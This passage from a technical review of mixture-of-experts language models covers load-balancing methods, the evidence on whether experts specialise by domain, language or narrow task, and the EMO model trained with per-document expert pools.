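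Switching to global balancing after only a tenth of the training gave just over half of the full benefit. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routers settling on their choices early. But switching away from global balancing late in training erased almost all of the benefit, so the routes were not permanently fixed. A researcher who finds little specialisation in a released model needs to know how its developers balanced the load throughout training.

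Global balancing can still leave the load on any one processor very uneven at a given moment, which accounted for most of a 5.8% slowdown in the 43-billion-parameter model. Adding back the small-batch loss at 1% of the global loss's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, but perplexity rose slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Balancing with a bias instead of a loss

The bias method that DeepSeek uses, often called auxiliary-loss-free balancing, comes from Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. They were concerned that the gradients from a balancing loss interfere with learning to predict text. Their method instead adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's selection score and changes it by a fixed amount u after each training step:

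bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(average load − load of expert i)

The sign function is 1 for an underloaded expert and −1 for an overloaded one. Suppose k is 1, u is 0.001, and a token's scores for experts 1 and 2 are 0.52 and 0.50. If expert 1 stays overloaded and expert 2 stays underloaded, the gap between their biased scores shrinks by 0.002 per step. After 11 steps, the router sends this token to expert 2 if the original scores haven't changed. The layer still multiplies expert 2's output by the original score of 0.50, because the bias affects only the selection.

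In a model with 3 billion parameters, this method lowered perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. The busiest expert in a layer received on average 4% more tokens than an even share with the bias, compared with 52% more with a balancing loss.

Wang and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the absence of interfering gradients. But they had defined the balancing loss over single sequences, whereas the bias responded to the load over a whole batch, so two things had changed at once. DeepSeek later separated them in its V3 report by also testing a balancing loss calculated over the whole batch:

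| Validation loss | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss over each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Balancing loss over the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Bias method | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The loss and the bias did equally well once both used the whole batch, so the amount of text they balance over seems to matter more than the choice between them. Qiu and colleagues' results support this. When they applied the bias method to only four sequences at a time, their 3.4-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 8.521, worse than with the small-batch loss. With 512 sequences, perplexity fell to 8.080, close to the 8.038 they got with the global loss.

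### DeepSeek's two 16-billion-parameter models

DeepSeek also compared how experts were used in two 16-billion-parameter models it had trained, one with a balancing loss over each sequence and the other with the bias method. It gave both models text from several domains of the Pile, a large public text collection, and divided each expert's load by the load it would have had if all experts were used equally. A value of 3 for code would mean that the expert processed three times its equal share of code tokens.

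The loads differed more between domains in the model trained with the bias method, and DeepSeek reports that this tended to hold in every layer. It shows the result in charts but gives no number summarising the difference. Like Qiu and colleagues, it measured which experts the router selected for each domain, but not whether the model's performance on that domain depended on them.

The V3 report extends the performance comparison, but not the specialisation comparison, to a model with 229 billion parameters. The bias method improved that model's results on most benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 74.5% on GSM8K, for example, but fell from 68.3% to 67.2% on MMLU. These gains are consistent with greater specialisation, but they could have other causes.

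Specialised experts can also cause problems after training. If many users ask about code at the same time, the experts that handle code become overloaded. DeepSeek runs extra copies of the busiest experts to solve this. It also trained V3 with a very weak balancing loss over each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance, so the released model was trained under slight pressure to spread each text over its experts.

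### What the leading open-weight models use

DeepSeek kept this combination of a bias and a weak sequence loss for its next model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The first few MoE layers of this model have no learned router (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). A fixed formula assigns each token to experts according to its number in the vocabulary, so a word such as "bank" uses the same experts in these layers whether the text is about rivers or money. The experts therefore specialise by token type and cannot specialise by meaning. Two copies of the model that used the same formula would route tokens identically in these layers, but this agreement would not be evidence that the training tasks had shaped their routes.

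Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the largest open-weight model as of late November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token. A fixed bias adjustment is hard to tune with so many experts because, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains, small steps adapt slowly and large ones make the load oscillate. In *Slicing and Dicing*, fixed steps also made the load much more uneven as the number of experts grew.

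Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates each expert's bias directly from the distribution of scores. For each token, the method calculates how far the expert's score is above or below the score needed for selection. Suppose these margins are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.4 for four tokens, and the expert should receive one token in four. A bias of −0.2 leaves only the first margin positive, so the expert gets its share, as long as the other experts' biases don't change. In Kimi K3, an even share is 16/896, or one token in 56.

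The amount of text matters for this method too. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that earlier implementations found the quantiles on each processor and averaged them, so the result depended on how the batch was divided. It introduces a way to calculate the quantiles exactly over the global batch.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the global balancing loss, according to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), but small-batch balancing hasn't disappeared. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that can train models with over a trillion parameters. The software can calculate the balancing loss over one sequence or over one processor's current batch, and it also offers the bias method. The global versions of the loss have been designed but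 not implemented.

Developers of the newest models say much less about specialisation than about balance. The V3 report has an appendix of charts on domain specialisation, but the V4 report's table of contents lists no equivalent. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions "perfectly balanced" training across processors but not specialisation.

Even the balance needs careful measurement, because the balancing loss can be lower for an uneven load than for an even one. Tao and colleagues give an example with two experts and six tokens, where k is 1. Expert 1 wins two tokens with a probability of 1, and expert 2 wins the other four with a probability of 0.6. Their token shares are 1/3 and 2/3, but their average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4:

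loss = 2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.93

This loss is lower than the 1 for perfect balance, although expert 2 receives twice as many tokens. Tao and colleagues call the pattern "token gerrymandering" because expert 1 has most of the probability but receives few tokens. In one of their training runs, the balancing loss fell while the load became more uneven. When they restarted from an earlier point with a tenth of the weight on the loss, the imbalance stopped rising. Studies of specialisation should therefore report how many tokens each expert receives as well as the loss.

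### Training method or size

Early studies of large MoE models found specialisation by token type but hardly any by domain. Qiu and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that model size doesn't fully explain the lack of domain specialisation, because models of the same size, trained on the same data, specialised more when the balancing loss covered more varied text. DeepSeek's comparison also supports this, although its two models differed in the balancing method as well as the amount of text.

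Model size still has an indirect effect. Developers divide batches between processors because their models are large, and this division made it convenient to balance load over small batches. Someone comparing a small network on one processor with a large model on a thousand could easily mistake this indirect effect for a direct one.

Small-batch balancing can also interfere with training designed to encourage specialisation. *EMO* (2026) describes a language model whose router must choose experts consistently within each document. Training was unstable with small-batch balancing, which required every small batch to use the experts evenly, but stable with global balancing, which let different documents use different experts.

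It is harder to say how much of the missing specialisation the training method explains. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor DeepSeek compared specialisation at hundreds of billions of parameters or tested whether separately trained copies of a model assign domains to experts in similar ways. A model could also develop distinct routes that aren't self-sufficient.

Global balancing may make it harder to remove experts. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested this in small mixtures of linear models that had more experts than the data required. Mixtures trained without a balancing penalty lost little accuracy when the surplus experts were removed, but those trained with a strong penalty needed nearly all of their experts. The same experts were removed for all the data, though, and an expert that a language model needs overall may still be unnecessary for a particular task.

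### Comparison with the small network's routing cost

Cook and colleagues' routing cost and the load-balancing loss can favour opposite outcomes, even though the routing cost could be called a task-driven form of load balancing because it also influences which experts the router uses. If the router in each of their three layers puts all its weight on the skip connection, the routing cost is zero, the best possible value. The load-balancing loss in each layer is then 3 × (1 × 1) = 3, the worst possible value, if the average routing weights serve as both the token shares and the probabilities. If the router instead gives all three experts equal weight, the balancing loss in each layer falls to 1, but the network's pathway complexity rises to 1,280.

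The routing cost therefore doesn't protect against collapse. The small network avoids collapse because skip connections alone can't solve the tasks and because the scaled cost stays low until the network has learned them. Cook and colleagues calculate the cost separately for each task. A single task is as narrow as a batch of pure code, but the cost doesn't suppress distinct routes because it never requires a task to use every expert.

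Switching a language model to global balancing removes a pressure against domain specialisation, but it doesn't add a pressure to use small experts for easy tasks. Adding that pressure would conflict with ordinary balancing, which would give large experts as many tokens as small ones. Meituan's method for zero-computation experts suggests that a developer could avoid this conflict by setting the share of selections for each size of expert separately and balancing the load only among experts of the same size.

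## Searches for specialised experts in released language models

Qiu et al. and DeepSeek were able to train pairs of models to find out what makes experts specialise. Most researchers only have access to released models, so they run text through one, record which experts it uses, and look for experts with a recognisable role. The titles of such studies from 2025 and 2026 give conflicting conclusions: specialisation "appears with scale", is a "myth", or is an "illusion".

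The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Experts respond to subject and meaning as well as to individual words, but most experts process text from several subjects, and the clearest divisions are among the neurons within experts. None of the studies establishes that this structure grows with model size.

### Word senses and model size

In 2024, the developers of two early open models, Mixtral and OpenMoE, looked for experts that handled particular topics and found hardly any. Mixtral, from Mistral AI, uses 2 of its 8 experts per layer for each token. OpenMoE's experts showed no coherent pattern across topics, languages or tasks, but they did specialise in certain tokens, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs.

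Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, suggest that these models had too few experts for finer specialisation. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give two other possible reasons: Mixtral's experts probably started as copies of one dense network, and OpenMoE may not have trained for long enough.

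Olson and colleagues at Intel Labs compared two sizes of Mixtral with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer, of which 8 process each token. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, like "bank" in a sentence about rivers and one about money. They asked each model to define the word in context and counted how many experts the two sentences shared in each layer. If routing depends only on the word, that number should be about the same whether or not the senses match.

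Models with few experts share more of them by chance, so the researchers normalised the count:

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Two random choices of k experts out of N share k²/N experts on average, which is 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.25 for R1. If two sentences share 1.4 experts in Mixtral, the score is (1.4 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. Sharing 5 experts in R1 gives almost the same score, (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.61.

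In all three models, sentences that used a word in the same sense shared significantly more experts than sentences that used it in different senses, so even Mixtral's routing doesn't depend only on the word itself. The difference was largest in the middle layers and increased with model size.

The normalisation corrects for chance, but not for how finely a router can separate tokens. With 256 experts, many have similar scores, so a slight change in a token's vector can change the selection. With 8 experts, the same two may still score highest. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the number of experts could itself explain the result. R1 also differs from Mixtral in its training data, load balancing and reinforcement learning. The two Mixtral models have the same number of experts, so comparing them better isolates the effect of size, but covers only two sizes. Sentences that use a word in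 different senses also tend to be about different topics, and the topic alone could affect routing.

There is some evidence that the proportion of active experts matters more than model size. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of code. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, did this better than those in Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8, even though Mixtral is larger, with about 47 billion parameters to Qwen3's 30 billion. The two models come from different developers, so this comparison has some of the same problems as Olson and colleagues'.

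Olson and colleagues appear to have dropped "appears with scale" from the title of a later version of their paper. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*.

### Experts that every subject uses

Wang, Xu and colleagues report almost the opposite of specialisation, a small group of experts that handles every subject. They call it the standing committee. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 7, 16 and 30 billion parameters, using the questions in MMLU. They sorted its 57 subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, physics, and business and law. Their method has three steps, which they apply to each layer:

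1. Record the router's probabilities for the last token of each question and average them over the domain.
2. Check that questions from the same domain have more similar probabilities than questions from different domains, and keep only the domains that pass.
3. Rank the experts in each domain. The candidates are those in the top k for more than 80% of domains. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and stability of rank.

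The overlap between two domains is the number of top-k experts that both use divided by the number that at least one uses. It averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With k at 8, two domains typically share seven or eight of their top experts, whereas two random choices of 8 from 64 would share one on average. The committees had two to five members and received up to 70.5% of a layer's routing weight.

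This is strong evidence about the last token but weak evidence about the rest of the text. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words, such as "Answer:", and the model then has to produce a letter. If these prompts did too, the researchers compared the same token in the same role across nine domains. A router could then produce an overlap of 0.87 even if it separated mathematics from law at every other token.

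The same problem affects their measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of it. If a model always sent the last token to the same 8 of 128 experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/128 = 0.94, and the measured value for Qwen3 is 0.95. The formula also gives a higher value for 8 experts out of 128 than for 8 out of 64, because 8 is a smaller fraction of 128. This alone would make the coefficient highest in the model with the most experts, a trend that leads Wang, Xu and colleagues to suggest that larger pools strengthen the committee.

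The committee's membership is also sensitive to k. In OLMoE, reducing k from 8 to 6 left only 39% of the original members, and raising it to 12 or 16 left less than 30%.

They also tested whether the committee matters by suppressing its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, compared with 3% before. In the late-layer test, only about 5% of the answers it did give were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The suppression may therefore have disrupted the way the model produces answers more than its stored knowledge.

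Suppressing experts that carry most of a layer's weight would probably harm the model whatever their role. A fair control would be to suppress other experts with similar weight, and Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't make this comparison systematically. The test also shows only that the committee is necessary. To show that it is self-sufficient, they would have to keep the committee and remove everything else.

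In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) also found that a few experts were used heavily over whole texts. They studied DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses 6 for each token, so even use would give each expert 9.4% of the tokens. Within each domain, a few experts handled more than half of the routing decisions. Some of these experts differed between English, French and mathematics, unlike a standing committee, which would be the same in every domain.

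Chaudhari and colleagues also argue that one expert accounts for most of the experts' effect on each token. They compared a layer's output using only the top expert with its output using all six, and found a cosine similarity as high as 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) But both outputs include the token's original vector, to which the experts add their updates, so the similarity can be high even when the updates are unrelated. For example, if the original vector has length 10 and two updates of length 2 are at right angles to it and to each other, the similarity of the two outputs is 100/104, or 0.96.

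Their test of the model's predictions is more convincing. Using one expert per token instead of six raised perplexity by only about 5%, which supports the use of expert paths that record only the top expert in each layer. A whole domain may still need many experts, because different tokens can have different top experts.

### Why similar tokens go to the same experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that the router multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix W. For two tokens with vectors x₁ and x₂, the difference between their scores obeys:

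‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the length of the difference between the vectors, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If the vectors are close, their scores must be close too.

This limit is often too loose to be useful, because W may stretch vectors most in directions that real tokens hardly use. The researchers therefore take the r directions in which the tokens vary most and write Π for the projection onto them, which discards everything else. Splitting x₁ − x₂ into the part that Π keeps and the part that it discards gives their first proposition:

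‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(x₁ − x₂)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(x₁ − x₂)‖

The proof uses the triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths). The last term is negligible if the main directions contain nearly all the variation.

Suppose W can stretch some vectors tenfold, but vectors in the main directions only threefold. If two tokens differ by 0.1 in those directions, each expert's score can differ between them by at most about 0.3, rather than the 1 that tenfold stretching would allow. If the lowest-scoring selected expert is more than 0.6 ahead of the next expert, both tokens get the same experts. When those two scores are nearly tied, even very similar tokens can get different experts.

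In Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens with very different vectors can receive the same expert scores, because the router matrix W turns each vector of 2,048 numbers into 128 scores. According to the paper's abstract, similar vectors are both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but the proposition proves only sufficiency. The paper's measurements on five models show that tokens with different vectors sometimes have similar scores.

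The proposition does more to explain domain specialisation than to refute it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs from the same collection had more similar vectors than pairs from different collections, and texts with similar vectors used similar experts. If a model represents mathematics differently from ordinary prose, the router can send the two to different experts.

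The researchers conclude that specialisation comes from the model's representations and not from the routing itself. The two are hard to separate because the router and the representations develop together in training, and experts in earlier layers help produce the vectors that later routers receive.

Their account also helps explain how experts can specialise by both token type and meaning. In the first layer, gpt-oss-20b routed the word "apple" to mostly the same experts whether the text was about everyday life or programming, but the overlap decreased in later layers. Vectors in early layers depend mainly on the token, while those in later layers contain more information about its context.

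The same argument weakens Olson and colleagues' second experiment, in which R1 worked through a simulated science problem. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features, on about 200,000 tokens from one layer. One feature was active on "Wait", "probably" and "attempt", and tokens with this feature often used the same experts. The researchers inferred that experts specialise in kinds of reasoning. But the router scores experts using the same vectors that the autoencoder breaks into features, so tokens that share a strong feature will tend to get similar scores anyway. Several of these experts also often handled "reactor" and "microscope", which were common words in the simulation.

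### What balancing hides from the router

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's second proposition concerns load balancing. They write each token's vector as x = μ + ξ, where μ is shared by all tokens and ξ varies from token to token and averages to zero. Their simplified balancing loss measures how far the average routing probabilities are from an equal share for each expert. They prove that a router that nearly minimises this loss must give every expert almost the same score for μ.

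The proof assumes that all scores are small, in which case softmax is roughly linear. With N experts, it gives expert i about:

1/N + (score of expert i − average score) / N

Averaging over many tokens cancels the contribution of ξ but not that of μ. Suppose the shared part, μ, gives four experts scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Their average probabilities are then about 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175. To make these probabilities equal, the router has to give all four experts the same score for μ, so that only ξ affects the selection.

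This could explain why small-batch balancing suppresses domain specialisation. When a batch contains only code, the information that identifies the text as code is part of μ, and the loss pushes the router to ignore it. In a mixed batch, that information varies between tokens, so it is part of ξ.

The evidence from released models fits the proposition but doesn't isolate the cause. In gpt-oss-20b, which had a balancing loss, token vectors became more alike in deeper layers and the router partly ignored what they shared. Two models trained with a bias method showed no such pattern. But one of them, Trinity-Mini, also had a different optimiser, and its vectors didn't become more alike with depth, so its router had less to ignore. The researchers say a rigorous test would require training new models.

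### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoEs. The figure of about 60% in their abstract comes from comparing the experts that processed different solutions within each MoE. It is easy to misread as a comparison of experts in different models.

For each solution, they ranked the experts by use and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 80% of selections. If five experts received 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the set would contain the first three. They then measured overlap in the same way as Wang, Xu and colleagues. Two sets of 20 experts that share 15 contain 25 different experts in total, so their overlap is 15/25, or 60%.

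When two writers solved the same problem, the experts used for their solutions overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one writer solved two different problems, and much higher when one writer solved the same problem twice. Changing the writer therefore affected expert use about as much as changing the problem, presumably because writers differ in style and method.

This is good evidence against each problem having its own route. Mathematics as a whole could still have a pathway, since all 30 problems come from one mathematics competition. The result also doesn't test consistency in Cook and colleagues' sense, because that would require separately trained copies of the MoE.

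Two further experiments show that the routing of a prompt can be a poor predictor of the routing of the answer. In the first, the researchers gave the model Ling-mini pairs of related requests, such as explanations of one concept in plain and in mathematical language. Both prompts in a pair used nearly the same experts. As the model wrote its answers, the routing stayed similar for some pairs and quickly diverged for others, and the researchers could not tell from the prompts which pairs would diverge.

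In the second experiment, gpt-oss-20b processed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon with nearly identical experts in its later layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, selected by their use on one handwritten paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics, but it rose substantially on answers.

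They suspect this happens because gpt-oss starts its answers in a standard way, so its last layers may already be preparing the same opening words while it reads any prompt. Removing the chat formatting from gpt-oss's input reduced the collapse, and ERNIE-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, didn't show it. This is another reason to be cautious about the standing committee, since a model prepares to answer at the last token of a prompt.

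### Narrow jobs and broad subjects

Herbst and colleagues argue that researchers have looked for the wrong kind of specialist. They think most experts do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), rather than cover a subject like biology or respond to single words.

Each expert was labelled using the 20 texts in which it changed a token's vector most, measured by its routing weight multiplied by the length of its output vector. A language model read these texts and wrote a one-sentence description of the expert. A second model then used the description to pick out, from a mixed set of 20 new texts, those on which the expert was active. Across selected layers of three models, most experts scored above 0.8 on this test, where 1 is perfect. One expert completed chemical names, another worked mainly on patents and legal documents, and a third handled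 the administrative geography of Iran.

The descriptions come from the inputs on which an expert is most active, and they may not fit the other inputs it processes. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert processes one token in eight, far more than any of these narrow tasks would require.

To check the labels, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts and calculated how much each expert directly raised the score of a chosen next word. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Only first place is informative, because OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. The control sentences, written for other experts, gave better evidence, because the router didn't select the expert in 80% of them. But the researchers didn't remove the experts,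 so other experts might have been able to do the same jobs.

They also grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's output differed from the layer's average. The difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence of narrow roles. However, such a measure tends to increase with finer categories. For example, if an expert promotes only closing brackets while its layer promotes opening and closing brackets equally, the difference appears only when the two kinds of bracket are in separate clusters. Even an expert on a broad subject would usually score higher with more clusters.

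Language is a broader category, and the evidence that experts separate languages is fairly good. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran the same content in Hebrew and English through two 30-billion-parameter models. For each expert, they calculated:

index = (Hebrew weight − English weight) / (Hebrew weight + English weight)

An expert with an average weight of 0.012 for Hebrew and 0.008 for English has an index of 0.2. The researchers counted anything beyond 0.1 in either direction as specialised. They then trained both models further on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English:

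| Model | Hebrew experts | English experts | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 28 | 44 | 56 |
| Qwen3 after further training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano after further training | 0 | 1 | 127 |

Two models of almost the same size thus differed greatly, and further training changed both without changing their size. The counts are hard to interpret because the researchers averaged each expert number's index over all layers. The same number refers to unrelated experts in different layers, so opposite preferences can cancel out. Their comparisons within each layer are more reliable, and show that the experts used for Hebrew and English differed most in the last layers, where the original models sent Hebrew tokens to a small group of experts.

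Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that experts come to specialise in function instead of language once a model has seen enough of both. Load balancing may also have contributed, since the routing changed much less when they turned off the balancing loss during the further training.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, went beyond observing the routing and changed it. They first used gradients to find the tokens in a question that most affect the model's loss, and called these domain-specific. They then scored each expert:

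score = share of the domain's tokens it processes × (share of those that are domain-specific − share that are not)

An expert that processes 20% of mathematics tokens, 70% of them domain-specific, scores 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08. Tripling the routing weight of the top-scoring expert raised accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions in all ten models tested, which had 3.8 to 120 billion parameters.

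This shows that changing one expert's weight can affect results, but the researchers report no comparison with a randomly chosen expert. Some of their other results suggest that steering may help for reasons unrelated to expertise. When they strengthened a larger group of experts in gpt-oss-120b, its chemistry score rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. Two quite different methods, one of which fine-tuned the model, raised the score to 78.0% and 79.8%. These similar gains suggest that the original model was failing in some general way, perhaps by not finishing its answers.

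The biology results for gpt-oss-20b are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. Multiplying the chosen experts' weights by 5 raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but multiplying them by 0.1, which should normally weaken them, also raised it, to 77.0%. With other numbers of experts, accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 77.4%, a variation larger than the reported gain.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

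If most experts do several jobs, the specialised units may be smaller than an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons in six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They measured a neuron's contribution to one token by multiplying its expert's routing weight by the neuron's activation and by the length of the vector through which it affects the output. They then combined these contributions over whole texts by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

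The researchers selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each of nine groups of texts. The groups covered chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, most of them in both ordinary and multiple-choice form. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared only 15% to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

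Different words don't fully explain the difference. When Zhou and colleagues counted only tokens that occurred in every sample, such as very common words, different groups shared more neurons than when all tokens were counted. But samples from the same group still shared 37 to 43 percentage points more than samples from different groups. The neurons used for the same tokens thus differed between subjects. This control covered just 6 to 11 distinct tokens, which made up 9% to 16% of the text.

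Each subject's neurons were concentrated in some experts, but those experts usually held neurons for other subjects too. In Qwen3, the top tenth of experts held 67% of a subject's selected neurons. Experts with a disproportionate share of one subject's neurons also tended to receive more of that subject's tokens. A researcher who looks only at experts could therefore correctly report either that an expert favours mathematics or that it handles many subjects.

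Specialisation did not clearly increase with model size. In OLMoE, the smallest model, samples from the same group shared 51 percentage points more neurons than samples from different groups. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the difference was 47 points. The range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a change at hundreds of billions of parameters.

Zhou and colleagues also removed neurons, which is closer to a self-sufficiency test. Keeping the 75% of neurons most important across eleven domains preserved 91% to 98% of performance on average. Keeping only half hurt some models badly, and Qwen3 solved only 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers chose the half using only the five domains in which the model writes text, it solved 63.4%. So different tasks need different neurons, but even this second selection kept only 62% of the original performance on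 tasks that involve writing.

### One model, several answers

The overlap measured in Qwen3-30B-A3B depends heavily on the method. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that different subjects shared 87% of the model's top experts, while Zhou and colleagues found that different kinds of text shared only 16% of its top neurons. The two studies used slightly different formulas, but that explains little of the gap.

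Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of tokens. Zhou and colleagues calculated the maximum possible overlap between subjects' important neurons, given how many each expert contributes to each subject. For Qwen3 it is 29%. So over whole texts, even the experts that hold these neurons differ considerably between subjects. The 87% figure is for the last token of a question, where every subject requires the same kind of answer.

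The studies also differ in whether they count selections or measure effects, and the two needn't agree. The last column of this table gives the pathway test to which each study is most relevant:

| Study | What it measured | Text | Pathway test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | Experts selected | Prompts about one word | Distinctness, by meaning |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Routing weights, and accuracy without the committee | Last token of each question | Distinctness (evidence against) |
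| Chaudhari and colleagues | Experts selected, and predictions with one expert | Whole texts | Distinctness, by domain |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Experts selected, and loss after removing experts | Prompts and answers | Distinctness, and self-sufficiency in two layers |
| Herbst and colleagues | Contribution of single experts | Texts where the expert is most active | Distinctness, by narrow task |
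| Bar Joseph and colleagues | Routing weights | Whole texts in two languages | Distinctness, by language |
| Do and colleagues | Accuracy after strengthening experts | Exam questions | None directly |
| Zhou and colleagues | Contribution of neurons, and accuracy after removing them | Whole texts | Distinctness, and partly self-sufficiency |

There is much less evidence for self-sufficiency than for distinctness. Ordinary MoEs generally do badly when researchers remove most of their experts, and none of these studies found a small group of experts that could handle a whole subject alone.

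No study retrained a model to test consistency, but two compared models in ways that don't depend on how the experts are numbered. In five of Zhou and colleagues' six models, the two groups of medical texts shared more neurons than any other pair, and in OLMoE the two Chinese groups did. Both of Bar Joseph and colleagues' original models sent Hebrew to a narrow group of experts in their last layers. These similarities are suggestive because the models come from several developers, but they may reflect the texts more than the routes, since medical texts resemble each other in any model and Hebrew is scarce in most training data.

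## A 14-billion-parameter model trained to have separable groups of experts

*EMO*, by Ryan Wang, Akshita Bhagia and Sewon Min of the University of California, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a language model trained so that a small group of its experts would work without the rest. The model, also called EMO, has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion for each token. When only a quarter of the experts are kept, EMO loses about one percentage point on tests of individual subjects, while an ordinary MoE trained on the same text loses about ten. So a language model of this size can have self-sufficient pathways, but here the training rule produced them. The evidence on whether they form without such a rule is mixed.

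### One pool of experts per document

The rule relies on the fact that a document is usually about one subject, so nobody has to label the training data. In each layer, it works as follows:

1. Average the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document.
2. Keep the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Let each token choose its top k experts from that pool only.

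If pₜ(i) is the probability that the router gives expert i for token t, and the document has T tokens, the pool consists of the d experts with the highest values of:

(1/T) · Σₜ pₜ(i)

The router then sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the remaining ones so that they sum to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), over all experts j in the pool

Suppose there are four experts, d is 2 and k is 1, and a document has three tokens:

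| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The pool is experts 1 and 2. Token 3 would have gone to expert 4, but within the pool its probabilities are 0.25 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 2, so it goes to expert 2.

EMO has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. One of the 128 is a shared expert, so the router chooses among the other 127. With a pool of 32, the 8 experts for every token in a document come from the same 32. In an ordinary MoE, the document's tokens could together use all 128. Different documents can have different pools.

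The average covers the whole document, including tokens the model hasn't yet predicted, so during training the pool contains a little information about later text. This doesn't affect the tests, where the model can use either all its experts or a fixed group that the researchers chose beforehand.

### Why the pool size varies

The rule needs global load balancing, because small-batch balancing would push the router to spread each document's tokens over all the experts. The researchers also saw fewer gradient spikes during training with global balancing.

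They also had to vary d. A model trained only with pools of 32 worked best with exactly 32 experts and got worse when it had all of them. For the final model, they drew d at random for each document, from 8 up to the full number of experts. These are the scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, with different numbers of experts left in each layer:

| Pool size in training | 8 experts | 16 | 32 | 64 | All |
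|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Random | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 38.1% |

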